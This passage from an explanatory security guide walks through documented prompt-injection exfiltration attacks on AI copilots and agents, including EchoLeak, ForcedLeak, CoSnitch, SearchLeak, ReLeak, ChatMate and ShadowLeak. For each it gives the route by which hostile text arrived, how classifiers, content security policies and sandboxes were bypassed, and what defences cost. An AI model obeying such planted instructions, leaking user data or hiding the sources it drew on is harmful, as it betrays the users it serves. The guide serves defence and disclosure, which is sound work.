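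Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped this assistant from writing the data into the ticket. The model could still read the private table, though, and an assistant with any other way to send data out could leak it. Most coding assistants ask the user to approve each tool call. Supabase recommends keeping these approvals on, but warns that users will tire of them.

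Supabase's main advice is never to connect an assistant to production data, meaning the live database of real customer records. Developers can use a test copy with invented or anonymised records, so that a successful attack yields nothing of value. The advice is sound, but Supabase admits in the same post that many of its users have no test copy and build their apps directly on the live database. These users are also the least likely to have anyone checking their security.

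Sometimes a developer needs the real tickets, for example to find out why customers can't log in. She can connect her assistant to the database with the support agent's rights instead of service_role. A hostile ticket could still mislead the model, but the database would reject the model's query for the private table.

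## Email, documents and web pages as input to office copilots

The hostile support ticket reached the developer's assistant by one route, but text from outsiders can reach an office copilot by at least seven. The employee usually can't tell which of these routes the copilot used to answer her question.

| Route | Who can write the text | What brings it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Any question for which the copilot searches the mailbox |
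| Shared files | Clients, suppliers, colleagues | The same, or asking for help with an open document |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | A question about the week ahead |
| Customer records | Anyone who fills in the company's web form | A question about that customer |
| Web search results | Any site owner | A question the copilot answers by searching |
| Opened web pages | The site owner, and anyone who can comment there | A request to summarise the page |
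| A link with a prompt inside it | Whoever made the link | A click |

A copilot searching a mailbox can retrieve and read a hostile email that the user has never opened. Both users and companies can overlook calendar invitations, which many calendar programs add before the user accepts. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, the rule that keeps labelled emails and files away from Copilot doesn't cover calendar invitations.

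Text from the first six routes arrives as retrieved content, which trained models tend to treat as information, but a prompt inside a link is entered as if the employee had typed it.

### EchoLeak: one email and a later question

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from published material, without reproducing it.

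The attacker's email must first get past Microsoft's classifier for indirect prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as office procedures for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The message got past the classifier, and it contained no malware for an ordinary mail filter to catch.

Copilot then has to retrieve the email, but the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on several everyday topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. If the index splits long emails into chunks, a question about any of these topics can bring a chunk containing the instructions into Copilot's context. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate, and Aim didn't know how Microsoft's search worked internally.

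Suppose the employee asks about leave for a colleague on her project. Copilot retrieves some internal documents and the attacker's email. Instructions in the email tell the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write it into a web address. The attacker can't name a file to steal, so he gets something that happens to be in the context at that moment, which may include the earlier conversation.

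The copilot in this attack couldn't send email, so the data had to leave through the displayed answer. Microsoft removed links to outside sites from answers, but its filter recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the simple formatting language that chat programs use. The researchers used another, but the employee would still have had to click the link. They then replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically. To load an image, the browser sends the whole address to the server, so any data written into the address reaches the server even if no image exists.

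### Content security policy

Another defence was the content security policy (CSP), a list that a website sends to the browser along with a page. It names the servers from which the page may load images, fonts, scripts and other material, with a separate rule for each kind. If the shop's policy allows images only from the shop's own server, the browser won't load one from anywhere else, whatever the chatbot's reply contains. Ordinary browser code enforces the policy, so instructions given to the model can't override it.

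Microsoft's policy didn't allow images from the attacker's server. But its list of permitted addresses had nearly 30 entries, and some covered whole families of addresses, including every address under Microsoft Teams. One Teams service fetched any web address it received, so the researchers put the attacker's address inside a request to that service. The browser sent the request because it went to a permitted Microsoft address, and the service passed it on to the attacker with the stolen data. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to a stranger's site.

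| Check | What it should stop | Why the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Emails that give orders to an AI | The orders seemed to address a person |
| Retrieval | Irrelevant text | The email covered many topics, and the search accepted outside mail |
| Link filter | Addresses of outside sites in answers | It missed another way of writing them |
| Content security policy | Requests to unknown servers | A permitted service forwarded the request |
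| Source references | Answers from an unseen source | The email told the model not to mention it |

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything hostile, though she does have to ask Copilot a question. She might notice only a broken image.

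Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked on a widely used product, but nobody has reported a criminal using it. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected. Victims would have struggled to notice such a theft, so the lack of reports from them is weak evidence that none occurred. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because its own service forwarded the requests and could have kept records of them.

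Ravia calls the theft of context an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent, and argues that precise names lead to precise defences. Willison (2025) objects that the pattern is old and needs no new term, since models have never been able to take the source of their text into account. He is right about the model, but the term may still help developers of the surrounding program, which can identify the email as external and the budget as internal, and keep them out of the same context.

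### Limits of a content security policy

In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that he reported from October 2025. Copilot could show a preview of a web page inside its answer. The policy on what the preview could load blocked most outside images but was looser for fonts, which a browser also requests from a server. A shared Word document could make Copilot find an email and put its contents into the address of a font, so that the browser's request for the font would send them to the server.

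He also found that the policy depended on the page where Copilot ran, because Word Online, Excel Online and SharePoint each sent their own, so a developer who tests an assistant on one page doesn't know whether it is safe on another. Microsoft finished the fix on 5 March 2026.

A policy also doesn't affect requests made outside the browser. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email made it open a web address that contained data from the inbox. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the request came from the provider's servers, so it might have bypassed both the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring. This too was a demonstration, and the flaw was gone by early August 2025.

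### ForcedLeak: a web form that fills an employee's records

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can answer employees' questions about customer records. Many of these records come from a public website, where a feature called Web-to-Lead turns each sales enquiry into a record of a "lead", or possible customer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm Noma found a way to attack an Agentforce agent through this feature and told Salesforce on 28 July 2025.

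The attacker types instructions into the form's description field, which is meant for comments (Dataconomy, 2025). The database stores the instructions as customer data until an employee asks the agent about that lead. The agent then reads them while it has access to the company's other leads. In the example Willison reproduces, the attacker asks the agent for the leads' email addresses and for an image whose URL contains them.

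Salesforce's content security policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so anyone could have bought the domain and received the requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took the domain back and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses. Noma scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10. The reports describe what attackers could have stolen but don't name a victim.

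Salesforce says its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a website about Salesforce. But a stranger's text can still reach the agent and could mislead an employee, for example by making the agent describe a worthless enquiry as urgent.

ForcedLeak would get past a rule that excludes outside email, because the company's own form had saved the outsider's text as an internal record. The shop has the same problem with delivery notes. To prevent it, the program has to store who wrote each field and copy that information along with the field. Otherwise the copilot receives the text with no indication of where it came from.

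### CoSnitch: a link that starts a prompt

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a group of flaws in Microsoft's consumer Copilot, the free assistant for private users. The security firm reported them in December 2025, and Microsoft published the fix, as CVE-2026-24301, on 18 August 2026. TecnoAndroid warns against confusing them with the flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The potential damage differs because the consumer product reaches only accounts that the user has connected, though these may well include a mailbox containing work email.

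Several assistants accept links that contain a prompt. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box, and the user decides whether to submit it. Copilot also accepted an undocumented setting in the link that submitted the prompt immediately, so clicking a link to a genuine Microsoft address could run an attacker's prompt in the user's logged-in session.

If the user had connected Gmail, the request could contain instructions for Copilot to find an email, write its contents into a web address and summarise the page at that address. When Copilot fetched the page, it sent the email's contents to the server. In one test, it retrieved an email with a password in plain text. Closing the browser tab didn't stop the process.

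The program itself put the attacker's text in the place reserved for the user, so marking outside text as untrusted would not have helped here. Before running the prompt, the program should have confirmed that the user submitted it, a much simpler check than any in EchoLeak. SearchLeak, a flaw that Varonis found in the business version of Copilot, also needed only one click on a link.

The researchers learned about the setting by asking Copilot why a link couldn't start a prompt by itself. Its explanations eventually included the setting that made this possible. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft has told Copilot to stop explaining its defences. That alone would be a poor fix, since anybody who already knew the setting could still use it.

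Varonis saw no sign that attackers had used the flaws. Microsoft's advisory, which rates them 8.8 out of 10, also records no exploitation.

### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an outsider inserts text into the notes that an assistant keeps about its user between conversations. In an example from CoSnitch, a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page containing text that human readers couldn't see. Copilot gave a normal-looking summary but also saved part of the hidden text to its memory.

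Varonis found that the poisoned note survives a password change or a switch to a new device because it is tied to the account. It remains until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it. In one demonstration, the note made Copilot tell its user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

Embrace The Red shows the same weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where memory was on by default. A shared document could add notes to Copilot's memory or delete them. In the most harmful version, the document made Copilot end its summary with an innocent-looking question. When the user answered, Copilot saved an instruction to send any password the user later mentioned to the researcher's server. Waiting for the answer helps the attacker because the save then seems to result from something the user typed.

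Microsoft reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025. Rehberger thinks the fix is probably more training and filtering, in which case a differently worded document might succeed again. Users saw only a small notice that the memory had changed. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to memory don't appear in the audit logs, so a company that suspects an attack can't look up when it happened.

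Memory poisoning is also the only technique in this group that people have clearly used on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant advertising in assistants' memories. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button produced a summary, but the prompt also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

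Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, not how many succeeded, and notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The harm is also hard to measure. Weeks after clicking such a button, an employee may ask which software the company should buy and get a recommendation written by the software's vendor. No data leaves the company, so neither a content security policy nor the lethal trifecta test would reveal the problem.

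### Browsing assistants

An office copilot that searches the web usually receives text from public pages. A browsing assistant works inside the employee's browser, where she may be logged in to her mail, the payroll system and her bank. It can read what she sees there and click on her behalf.

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a recipe site can't read a bank's page open in another tab. An assistant that reads the recipe and can also operate the bank's page can give the recipe site a way to act on that page. The bank can't distinguish the assistant's clicks from the customer's, because both come from the customer's logged-in session. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a forum summary of press coverage, mentions an attack that made Perplexity's browser, Comet, start password recovery for the user's Gmail account.

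Web pages also contain text that only software reads. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in August 2025, it put instructions in invisible form fields, the page's address and the tab title. Results it has published since then show a large improvement.

| Date | What Anthropic tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version acting without approvals, 123 test cases | 23.6% |
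| August 2025 | The same with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific kinds of attack, before and after safeguards | 35.7%, then 0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 with further safeguards | About 1% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, against known effective techniques | Below 0.08% |
| August 2026 | Three newer models, on the test from the pilot | 0% |

Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection. When the rate was about 1 percent, Anthropic wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". The rows don't form a single series, because the tests differ. The best evidence of progress is Anthropic's report, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, that the newest models now withstand the attacks in the pilot's own test, even without the additional detectors. But that test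 is a year old, and real attackers can try new methods.

These figures all come from the company that sells the product. Even if they hold outside its tests, an attacker whose page is read by 10,000 assistants would succeed eight times at a rate of 0.08 percent. The damage would then depend on which services those eight users are logged in to.

Anthropic therefore also limits what the assistant may do. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes permissions for individual websites and a request for confirmation before the assistant publishes, buys or shares personal data. The pilot blocked some kinds of site entirely, including financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Blocking sites prevents some of the worst outcomes, but it also prevents useful work such as sorting a bank statement. The newer version checks whether each action fits the user's request, which saves the user many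 confirmations. But the check has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy, so a company has to decide whether that is acceptable for the pages its staff have open.

For general research, an employee can use the assistant in a separate browser profile where she isn't logged in to anything. A hostile page can still distort the assistant's answer, but it can't make the assistant use her accounts. She also loses some convenience, because the assistant can no longer use those accounts to book a flight it finds.

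### Design choices and what they cost

No single measure covers all the attacks in this section.

| Measure | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | Memory note from a web page | Link that submits a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude outside mail | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Keep outside and inside text in separate answers | Stops it | Stops it if the record shows who wrote each field | No effect | No effect |
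| Mark outside text for the model | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | No effect |
| Disable tools while the model reads outside text | No effect | No effect on the image | Stops it | No effect |
| Ask the user before saving a note | No effect | No effect | Stops it if she reads the question | Stops only planted notes |
| Let links fill in a prompt but not submit it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if she reads the prompt |

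When Aim disclosed EchoLeak, it knew of no setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft is now previewing one that stops Copilot from processing outside email, with general release planned for early 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the setting and confirmed that Copilot no longer finds messages from outside senders, although they remain in the inbox. The setting also applies to old messages, so Copilot can answer the same question differently once it is turned on.

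The setting checks only the sender's domain, as Asböck notes, so it would treat a hostile message as internal once a colleague had forwarded it. It also excludes mail from a sister company that uses a separate Microsoft 365 account, even if the two have set up a formal link. A payroll clerk may hardly notice the setting, but for a salesperson, whose mail comes mostly from customers, it removes much of the reason for having a copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to people attackers are likely to target, such as executives.

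A less drastic rule is to let the copilot read outside mail but not combine it with internal documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user explicitly asks. The employee could still have a supplier's email summarised, and the context would contain no internal documents to steal. She couldn't ask whether the supplier's quotation fits the project's budget, because the answer depends on both the email and internal documents. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail under such a rule, yet their table of defences, which is theoretical because they ran no tests, marks the rule as failing to stop the complete attack. Their written claim is more convincing, since instructions in an email can't affect the model if the email never enters the context.

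Marking outside text for the model barely reduces the copilot's usefulness but, like role tags, doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in that text. If the copilot also shows the employee its sources, the program has to add them rather than the model, because the email used in the EchoLeak attack contained instructions not to mention it.

Separating reading from acting means the model has no tools while outside text is in its context. The copilot can then summarise a web page but can't send mail or save a note in the same step. The employee has to start the next step herself, which slows routine work such as answering simple enquiries. EchoLeak shows that this separation is incomplete if the program treats displaying an answer as harmless. Displaying an answer that makes the browser contact a server is also an action, so it needs the same restrictions as sending an email.

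Embrace The Red recommends that an assistant save a memory note automatically only when the user's original message clearly asked for one. Otherwise the assistant should propose the note and wait for approval. A "yes" to some other question shouldn't count as consent, so the program should display the exact text of the note with its own save button. This makes memory less convenient, because the assistant no longer saves preferences on its own. Logging every change, along with the document or page the model was reading at the time, doesn't inconvenience the user and lets the company remove all the notes that came from a hostile source.

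## How data leaves: web requests, displayed answers, generated files and code sandboxes

A hostile email may lead the office copilot to find an invoice and copy the bank details into its answer. The answer appears on the employee's own screen, and she has the right to read the invoice, so no outsider has learned anything yet. The attacker gets the details only if some component then sends them somewhere he can read them.

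Ordinary program code controls most of these components, so a developer can restrict them without relying on the model. Finding them all is harder, because only one of the six exits in the table is meant for sending messages. The others send data as a side effect of opening, displaying, inspecting or calculating something. The table assumes a copilot that runs on a provider's servers.

| Exit | What sends the data | Does the browser's content security policy apply? | Can the employer see the request? |
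|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched web address | The provider's server | No | Not on its own network |
| Loaded image or font | The employee's browser | Yes | Yes |
| Clicked link | The employee's browser | Usually not | Yes |
| Generated file | A service that inspects stored files | No | Not on its own network |
| Message tool | The mail or chat system | No | Yes, in the mail log |
| Code with network access | The server that runs the code | No | Not on its own network |

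A tool that only reads the web can also send data in a page's address if the model can choose the address. Most servers accept addresses of 2,000 characters, which is enough for a password or a short email. Search terms leave the company too, but they go to the search engine, where the attacker normally can't read them.

SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that Copilot and most similar products have guardrails against submitting web forms or sending email. Attackers therefore turned to images and links in the displayed answer.

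### SearchLeak: three faults and one click

In June 2026, Varonis disclosed an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (CVE-2026-42824). Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) divides it into three stages.

The first stage is a link that submits a prompt automatically, as in CoSnitch. The prompt was in the part of the address meant for a search query, and Copilot treated text there as instructions as well as search terms. Filters for fraudulent links were unlikely to block the link because it used a genuine Microsoft address. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis had reported the same technique in the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it there in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that it still worked in the business version.

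In the second stage, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the stolen text. Microsoft's program converted the code for such images into harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

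The content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a function that fetches a picture from a given address using Bing's own servers. In the third stage, the browser sent a permitted request to Bing, and Bing fetched the attacker's address with the stolen text in it. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request of the attacker's choosing.

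Web developers have known about the second and third kinds of fault for more than ten years, but without the LLM, neither would have been of much use to an attacker here. An outsider could make Bing fetch an image from his server, but he had no secret to put in the image's address. A browser that briefly displays raw page code does no harm unless an attacker can influence that code. An ordinary search page would have taken the words from the link and returned a list of matching emails, without copying any of them into an image address. Copilot could copy an email there because it treated the words as instructions, which let their author decide both what to look up and where to put it.

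Varonis says the attack needed all three faults. Fixing any one of them would have stopped it but left the other two for other researchers or attackers to exploit.

Varonis also lists salary data and acquisition plans among the data an attacker could have taken. This follows from the employee's access rights, but its worked example takes only the subject line of one email. Even a subject line can be useful to an attacker, because some services put login codes there, and The Next Web points out that codes in an inbox often remain valid for several minutes.

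Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but the flaw scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the common CVSS scale because the victim had to click a link. A company that ranks risks by score alone would have put it well below EchoLeak, which scored 9.3, though a single click on a Microsoft link is a small obstacle. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and, according to The Next Web, saw no evidence of malicious use.

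### What an address allowlist can and can't do

An address allowlist names the servers a component may send requests to. A content security policy is one example, and a developer can also use an allowlist for a tool that fetches web pages or for the network around a code sandbox. The list limits where a request goes first, but it doesn't control what the receiving server does with the request. EchoLeak used this gap to get data out through a Teams service, and SearchLeak used it to get data out through Bing.

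Varonis therefore advises companies to look for any permitted server that fetches addresses supplied by users. This check is useful, but a permitted server can be unsafe for other reasons. If the list permits a popular file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there and receive the data in it. If a company lets a permitted domain expire, as Salesforce did, someone else can buy it. An entry that covers a whole family of addresses also permits services that nobody considered when writing the list, including ones that don't exist yet.

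The shop can avoid most of this. Its chatbot only needs to display product photographs, so the list can have a single entry, a server that stores the shop's own pictures and never forwards requests. Microsoft has a harder job because its copilot relies on many Microsoft services, including a search engine, which has to fetch other people's web pages. SoylentNews describes Copilot as having blanket permission to send requests to Microsoft's domains.

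A stricter alternative is to prevent the model from writing image addresses. The program numbers the permitted images, the model picks a number, and code inserts the matching address, so the browser never requests an address that the model composed. The employee loses images from the open web, but this matters little in a summary of her mail.

### ReLeak: three more exits

The team that found EchoLeak at Aim Security now works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) calls all three "zero-click", like EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the hostile messages.

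All three begin like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot reads while doing something else for the employee. Microsoft's protection against indirect prompt injection had some effect. According to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". Copilot didn't ask the employee before sending anything out.

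| Exit | CVE number | What contacted the attacker's server | Date of the fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing | 15 November |
| Generated document | CVE-2026-124132 | A background service that processes stored files | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | The sandbox in which the code ran | 17 September |

The image-based leak closely resembles the last stage of SearchLeak. Copilot put confidential text into an image address, the browser requested the image and Bing forwarded the request. TechRadar mentions Teams instead of Bing, but Teams was the service used in EchoLeak. Bing was again a permitted address that forwarded requests to third parties, though it is unclear from the published summaries whether this was the same Bing function as in June. Cato reported its attacks between 29 July and 20 August, within about two months of Varonis'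 disclosure.

Data could also leave through a generated document, without involving the browser. Copilot created a file containing a web address with stolen text in it and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage services. A background service then inspected the file and opened the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, it worked even after the chat had ended, so an employee who noticed something odd and closed the window could have been too late.

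A developer could easily miss this route because the copilot only saves a file inside the company, which looks safer than sending an email, and the service that inspects the file belongs to a different product. To find such cases, someone has to check which programs will open each piece of output after the copilot produces it. Search indexers, preview generators and virus scanners may all visit links. Code can remove external addresses from generated files before saving them, but the employee then has to restore any they wanted, such as the sources in a report.

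In the last attack, the copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. But the block depended partly on settings inside the sandbox, which the code it was supposed to restrict could change. A block in the network outside the sandbox would not have had this weakness.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that an attacker could use the three routes for extracting data separately or together, although the researchers didn't demonstrate all three in one attack. Cato knew of no affected customers.

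Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw within four to seven weeks of Cato's report and the other two flaws within about three to four months. By early December it had published details of only the code interpreter flaw, which had a severity of 8.6 out of 10.

Between January 2025 and August 2026, three sets of attacks got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image and a trusted Microsoft service. The researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak is therefore fair for leaks through images. They also warn that attackers will have more ways to exploit the same weakness to extract data as Copilot gains more ways to act. But Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism. The three successes also don't show how many attempts Microsoft's defences stopped. Researchers with AI agents can test far more messages than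 they could in early 2025, so they may find more flaws even in a safer product.

Closing exits one at a time also becomes less reliable as their number grows. If a developer has a 95 percent chance of closing each of six exits properly, and the chances are independent, the chance of closing them all is

$$0.95^6\approx 0.74$$

An attacker would find at least one open exit for data in about a quarter of such products. Adding a feature that creates another exit makes an open one more likely, so the developer should consider that risk when deciding whether to add the feature.

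### Hosted code sandboxes

The office copilot needs its code tool because language models are poor at mechanical calculation. The model writes a short program, and a code interpreter runs it and returns the result. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way for spreadsheets, charts and uploaded documents. The program runs in a sandbox on the provider's servers. (A developer copilot may run its code on the developer's own machine instead.)

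Malicious input can cause a model to write harmful code, so the sandbox has to be safe whatever code it runs. Code that adds up a column needs one spreadsheet and a place to write the answer, not the employee's login, other people's files or the internet. The provider can delete the sandbox after each task so that nothing a hostile document leaves behind affects the next one.

Code in a sandbox without internet access can't download a missing software library or look up today's exchange rate. The provider can install common libraries in advance, and the program around the model can fetch the exchange rate and pass it in as a file. That program chooses the web address, so the model can't hide data in it.

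Data can leave a code sandbox through its output even when the sandbox has no network connection. If the output is a document containing a web address, another service may open that address, as in ReLeak. If the output is text, the model may put it into an image address. The developer therefore has to handle these routes separately from the network block.

### ChatMate: the layer beneath the sandbox

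In 2026, researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs, part of a data-security company, showed that a sandbox can also fail through the layer it runs on. In their ChatMate attack (CVE-2026-32193), an employee uploads a document and asks Copilot about it. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot run code in its sandbox.

The sandbox was a container, a closed-off environment that shares a larger machine, called a node, with other software. The node runs the system that starts and manages containers. The sandbox had no internet access, but the node did, according to a Japanese news report, Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* ("Rubrik discloses Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability and the attack method ChatMate").

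| Layer | What it should have prevented | What went wrong | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's own check on code | Running code that explores its surroundings | It judged code by its apparent purpose | Not applicable |
| Sandbox | Access to anything outside the task | The code gained administrator rights inside it | No |
| Container system on the node | Access from the sandbox to the node | It accepted a file path that led outside the permitted area | Yes |

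Copilot's own check was the weakest layer. Lahav reports that code with an innocent-looking purpose got past it, although in rare cases Copilot rejected the code as suspicious. The decisive failure was in the container system, because without that failure the code would have had administrator rights only in an environment with no outside connection.

Once the code reached the node, it opened a channel through which the attacker could send Copilot further instructions and read its complete answers. Unlike the sender of the EchoLeak email, he didn't have to guess what the employee would ask, and could choose each question after reading the previous reply. In a demonstration of about 35 seconds, he asked for every document containing passwords and for summaries of private meetings. The employee saw only a harmless answer about the document she had uploaded.

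Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and distinguishes it from Reprompt, Varonis' earlier attack on the consumer Copilot. Reprompt also used each reply to decide on the next instruction, but it did so through internet access that the product was supposed to have, while ChatMate had to break out of the sandbox to get a connection.

Rubrik Zero Labs also describes the attack as "relatively easy to do", which may be true for someone who already has the finished document. Building the document was harder. Heath Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, counts five stages, and Microsoft paid the researchers $48,000 for their report. An ordinary criminal would probably have tried an image instead.

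The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2026. Head Topics says Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April, while Callahan places the patch in the June security updates. June may be when Microsoft published the details. Customers didn't need to install anything.

Lahav said the sandbox failed because it exposed more to attack than it needed to, and that sandboxes for AI are in principle the same as older ones. A provider can remove unneeded functions from the sandbox and restrict the node's own connections to the few services it needs. An attacker who broke out would then also have to get through one of those services. A company that rents a copilot can't inspect these defenses and can only ask the provider which layer blocks the traffic and whether an outside firm has tested that layer.

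### ShadowLeak: requests from the provider's servers

A company that monitors its own network can still miss data theft through a hosted assistant. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research that the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025, OpenAI's servers requested a web address that contained the stolen data. A company's firewall would have logged only the employee's normal connection to ChatGPT. The company could later have found the hostile email in the employee's mailbox, but OpenAI held the record of the request.

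Before connecting a mailbox to an assistant, an employer can ask whether the provider will supply a log of every web address the assistant opens, with the time and the user. Without such a log, the employer may never find out what data left. Using separate sessions for mail and web research also helps, provided the session with mailbox access has no tool for opening web pages.

### Checking whether an address is already public

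In early 2026, OpenAI described a check meant to stop agents from leaking private data through the web addresses they open. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the program looks it up in an index of public web pages, compiled without access to any user's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it can't contain something the model has just read in a private email. If it isn't, the agent looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address.

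Checking whether an address is already in an index solves a problem that allowlists leave open. A permitted server can forward a newly composed address, but an address containing the employee's bank details won't be in the index, even if the server is reputable. The check also doesn't require anyone to decide which of millions of websites to trust.

The model can still reveal something by choosing between addresses that are all public. An attacker who has $n$ pages in the index, and can see which of them the agent opens, learns up to

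$$k\log_2 n$$

bits of information from $k$ requests. With 1,000 pages, two requests can distinguish 1,000 × 1,000 possibilities, which is enough for a six-digit login code. An email of 2,000 characters would need about a thousand requests, at five bits a character. A limit on how many pages the agent opens for one task would therefore prevent the theft of long documents but not of short codes. Radware demonstrated the principle with ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak that used a set of ready-made addresses instead of composing new ones. With the index check, the attacker also has to get such pages indexed first.

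Many harmless addresses, such as a link to a shared document or a page that went online this morning, aren't public either. Each of these produces a warning, and users who see many warnings tend to approve them. The check also covers only requests that pass through it, so it doesn't affect emails or code that contacts a server directly. OpenAI acknowledges that a page in a public index can still contain hostile instructions.

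### Lenovo's "Lena": when the answer attacks the reader

A visitor to the shop's public chatbot can read its replies, so he doesn't need a hidden way to get data out. The danger in displaying replies is that someone else's browser will run part of one as code. This attack, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker act on a website as the person viewing the page.

In August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. A single message combined a product question with instructions on how to format the answer. The model included HTML in its reply, and the website displayed the reply without sanitizing it.

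At first the code ran only in the visitor's own browser, which gained him nothing. But Lenovo's system stored the conversation, and when he asked for a human, a support agent opened it and her browser ran the code too. The code could send her session cookie, which keeps her logged in, to his server. He might then have used the cookie to access the support system as her. Cybernews reported the flaw to Lenovo, which fixed it before the article appeared. The article describes what an attacker could have done, not an actual theft.

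The website lacked several checks that don't depend on the model's judgement. The chat page should have treated the reply as text. The support staff's page should have done the same with the stored conversation, even if the chat page had already cleaned it. A strict content security policy could have stopped the browser from running the code or contacting an unknown server. The website can also mark the session cookie so that code on the page can't read it, although hostile code could still act within the open page.

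The shop's handover to staff needs the same protection, because even a chatbot with no tools can produce a reply that attacks the support employee who reads it. OWASP's 2026 list ranks improper output handling tenth, but it may deserve more attention for this chatbot, since the employee can probably see every customer's orders.

To make replies safe, the program can insert the model's text as plain text and add a few kinds of formatting itself, such as bold type and lists. If it shows the reply as it arrives, it has to do this to each piece before the browser displays it, because cleaning only the finished answer would repeat the mistake in SearchLeak. It can also wait for the complete answer and clean it once, which is simpler to get right, but the customer then sees an empty window for a few seconds.

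## Developer copilots: repositories, terminals and build pipelines

A developer copilot is designed to run code that a model has written, whereas Lenovo's website ran part of a model's reply as code by mistake.

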